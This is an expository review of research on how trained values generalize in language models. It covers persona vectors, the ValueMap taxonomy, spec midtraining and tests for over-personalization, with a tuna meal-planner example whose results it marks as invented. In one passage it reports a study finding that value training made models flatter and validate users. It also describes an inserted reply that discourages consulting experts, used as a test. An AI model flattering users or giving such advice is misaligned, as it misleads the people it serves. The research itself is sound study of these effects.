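A developer would like to know about these side effects before training. Liu and colleagues represented each value in five ways, calculated how similar each pair of values was under each representation, and checked whether more similar pairs had higher transfer.

The simplest representation was an embedding of a 10-to-25-word description of each value. The similarity between two descriptions barely predicted transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The same embedding model predicted transfer much better when it compared examples of replies that followed or violated each value. The best methods used the trained model's internal activity and reached a correlation of 0.45. One of these, the persona vector, is the average difference between a model's activity on replies that follow a value and on replies that oppose it.

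No method of this kind could have reached a correlation of 1, because it gives each pair of values a single similarity score, while training on the first value may affect the second more than training on the second affects the first. Liu and colleagues estimated the highest possible correlation at about 0.89. The best methods fell well short of that, and a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about 20% of the variation in ranks. Computing persona vectors from the training data instead of generic examples brought no significant improvement.

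The poor result for descriptions may be partly due to the embedding model, which is small by current standards. The researchers didn't have a strong language model or a person read two descriptions and predict what training would do, and either might have beaten 0.05.

Since developers train models on many values at once, Liu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each of 64 sets of six values. They called a set coherent if its values were similar on average. To test whether the model would return to its values after a lapse, they inserted a reply that violated one of them, as though the model had written it, and had the user ask to hear more. In one example, a gardener wants a plain yes or no about pruning roses before a frost. The inserted reply is meant to give a confident recommendation and tell the gardener not to bother consulting local experts.

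Models trained on sets of values that were more coherent, as measured with persona vectors, recovered more often (ρ = 0.43). Coherence based on written descriptions had no reliable relationship with recovery (ρ = 0.12). Coherence alone is a poor basis for choosing a set, because six near-duplicates would be very coherent but would leave out most of what people want. It is more useful for identifying pairs of values that may be hard to train together.

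The same similarities can sort values into groups. Liu and colleagues applied a method they call ValueMap to 266 values from real conversations with Claude and obtained four:

| Group | What its values support |
|---|---|
| Attunement | Users' relationships and emotional growth |
| Rigor | Careful reasoning and good work |
| Stewardship | The welfare of society and of third parties |
| Integrity | Professional norms and truth-seeking |

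To test the groups, the researchers checked whether training models on values in the same group had similar effects. ValueMap scored 2.61 standard deviations above random groups, compared with 0.95 for a taxonomy based on written descriptions and 1.62 for one based on theories of human values. However, the four groups changed when the researchers rebuilt the taxonomy with a different model. Agreement between the two versions was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical.

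### Specifying a value by name

Liu and colleagues' results are a reason for developers not to rely on a model to extend "honesty" in a specification to whatever sounds like honesty. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained eight open models on 15 named values and found that training on one value also brought out related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on any of the values made the models sound more human and made them more inclined to validate and flatter users.

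People disagreed about the names too. When three annotators looked for values in the same replies, they had no answer in common for 46% of the examples. At least one annotator saw empathy in only 38% of the replies that software had labelled as showing it. Arora and colleagues suspect that people expect empathy from every chatbot and mention it only when a reply goes further than usual.

Developers can influence how a model generalizes a value by explaining the value in words. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the other's by a fondness for American things. They then trained both copies on the same statements of those preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred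 affordable items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on cultural and economic questions. Because the cheese data were identical, this difference must have come from the explanations. By analogy, a planner that stores "no tuna, because of the mercury" has a better chance of extending the preference correctly than one that stores only "no tuna".

None of this shows how far people want a value to extend. Suppose that training on honest creative feedback gives a G of 0.25 both for correcting bad advice and for offering opinions on the user's marriage, even though many users would welcome the corrections and resent the opinions. G measures how models generalize, using scores from an AI judge. Wynn and colleagues' held-out actions came closer to testing what people want, because people had rated them. But the ratings were averages over a group, so judging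 whether a value has gone too far for a particular user still requires asking that user.

### Reading a concept from inside the model

Instead of asking people what they mean by a concept, a designer might find the concept's internal direction, as persona vectors do, and check what lies along it. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that this direction depends on which model wrote the examples used to compute it. They gave two language models identical prompts to write contrasting texts for six concepts. From each set of texts, they computed the concept's direction inside a reward model, a network that scores replies as people would.

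Eldagla and colleagues compared the two writers' directions by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.667. For creativity it was 0.953, but for repetition it was −0.248, so the two directions pointed partly opposite ways even though both sets of texts were correct. Directions from two halves of one writer's texts typically had a cosine of about 0.95, so chance doesn't explain the difference between writers. They recommend using one writer and reporting which, or averaging over several.

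Persona vectors also depend on example texts, so the same problem could affect Liu and colleagues' results. Their method may be less vulnerable because it uses the pattern of similarities among many values, and that pattern had an average correlation of 0.84 across models that wrote their own examples.

A direction can also be stable without controlling what the model does. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested three models and found that the direction that best detects a concept isn't the one that best changes behaviour. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) found a similar mismatch in two reward models. A component's apparent contribution to a score did not predict the effect of replacing its activity (the average correlations were −0.26 and −0.03). Internal directions can suggest which cases to test, but the designer still has to test how the planner behaves.

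### A held-out test by taxonomic distance

The word-learning experiments provide a design for such a test. For each set of examples, Xu and Tenenbaum included two new objects from the same narrow category, two that shared only the basic-level category and four that shared only the broad one. The other 16 of the 24 test pictures came from different domains. Lewis and Frank's replications used the same kind of array, and *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) reanalyses the 172,800 decisions that people made about single pictures in them. A designer could adapt the method to preferences as follows:

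1. Collect users' verdicts on some tuna dishes and train the planner on them.
2. Hold out other tuna dishes (subordinate distance), dishes with other fish (basic) and dishes with other meat (superordinate). Include a few dishes without flesh, to catch accidental features such as "served cold".
3. Record which held-out dishes the planner would offer each user.
4. Ask the same users which of these dishes they would object to, and repeat some of the questions a few weeks later.

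The planner can make two kinds of error. It extends the dislike too far when it withholds a dish the user would welcome, and too little when it offers a dish the user objects to. The table gives *invented* results for two planners. Fifty users who had refused tuna each judged four dishes at each distance, so each row contains 200 verdicts. The "too far" percentages are shares of the welcome dishes, and the "too little" percentages are shares of the unwanted ones.

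| Held-out dishes | Unwanted | Welcome | Planner A: too little | Planner A: too far | Planner B: too little | Planner B: too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other tuna | 180 | 20 | 18 (10%) | 4 (20%) | 6 (3%) | 16 (80%) |
| Other fish | 100 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 50 (50%) |
| Other meat | 40 | 160 | 30 (75%) | 2 (1%) | 4 (10%) | 28 (18%) |

Both planners make 22 errors on tuna, 60 on other fish and 32 on other meat, so both are right 81% of the time. But planner A offers half of the fish dishes that people object to, while planner B withholds half of the fish dishes that people would enjoy. Planner B would probably look better in everyday use, because users rarely complain about dishes they never see.

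Comparing the planners with a simple guess also helps. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts misbehaviour in language models from their training data, and one of its baselines is a majority vote among other models trained on the same data. The equivalent here is to predict, for each kind of dish, the answer most tuna-refusers gave. That guess makes 20 errors on tuna, 100 on other fish and 40 on other meat. Both planners do slightly worse than this on tuna, and most of their advantage over it comes from other fish.

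### A wrong cut-off or a missing concept

The two error rates can also help to show what needs fixing. Psychologists distinguish how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. A standard measure of the first is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of unwanted dishes that the planner withholds, and F is the share of welcome dishes it withholds. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. For other fish, planner A has H = 50% and F = 10%, so d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. Planner B has H = 90% and F = 50%, so d′ = 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. The planners distinguish unwanted fish from welcome fish equally well and differ only in their cut-off, the level of certainty required to withhold a dish. The designer can fix either planner's bias by moving that cut-off.

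A planner that withheld half of the unwanted fish dishes and half of the welcome ones would have a d′ of 0, and changing its cut-off would not help it tell them apart. It might lack the concept of fish, or it might have the concept but not know which users object to fish. To find out, the designer could add each user's response to one salmon dish to the training data. If predictions about cod then improve while those about chicken stay much the same, the planner probably had the concept and needed the evidence. If it withholds cod and chicken equally from users who refused salmon, it probably needs a new feature to represent fish.

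Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, used this distinction to study language models that must decide whether a stored preference applies to a new request. They compared the models' decision scores directly instead of using d′, which assumes that scores are equally spread in both groups. When they asked one model only to label preferences, it correctly rejected 99% of those it should have ignored. When they asked the same model to write replies, the replies reflected those preferences strongly, scoring 9.44 on a ten-point scale. Just telling a model that it would have to write an answer made it more likely to apply preferences but hardly changed its ability to tell the cases apart. Subtracting a fixed number from the decision score reduced the problem. The designer of a meal planner should test the menus it produces, because its answers to "Does this preference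 apply?" may look much better than the menus.

### Cases that the taxonomy misses

An assistant can also apply a preference too broadly or too strongly. *PersEvalBench* (2026) includes a user who refuses to see tribute bands and later wants a restaurant for their parents' anniversary, where the refusal is irrelevant. Another user insists on private one-on-one sessions and would like a female practitioner "if possible". An assistant that puts the practitioner's gender ahead of the private sessions has treated a mild preference as a requirement. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) contrasts a reasonable extension with an excessive one. Someone who likes bullet points in work emails may well want an outline of a project meeting, but that's no reason to be blunt with them in casual chat.

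The held-out dishes should therefore vary in whether the user's reason for avoiding a food applies to them, as well as in the type of food. For a user who avoids tuna during pregnancy, they should include unpasteurised cheese while she is pregnant and tuna after the birth.

Fifty users would be too few for firm conclusions about the smaller groups. Planner A withheld 4 of the 20 welcome tuna dishes, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 6% to 44%. One person's four answers also tend to be similar, so recruiting more users is better than giving each user more dishes. The repeated questions indicate how accurate a planner can be, since no planner can match both answers when a user reverses a verdict.

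A developer could run the same test on the values in a constitution. It could ask people who have requested honest feedback on a poem whether they would also want it on another poem, a business plan and their marriage. Psychologists haven't established a basic level for values, so the developer would have to order the cases by how similar people judge them to be. If people want honest feedback on the business plan in 80% of cases and the trained model gives it in 50%, the value has transferred too little, even if its G is high.
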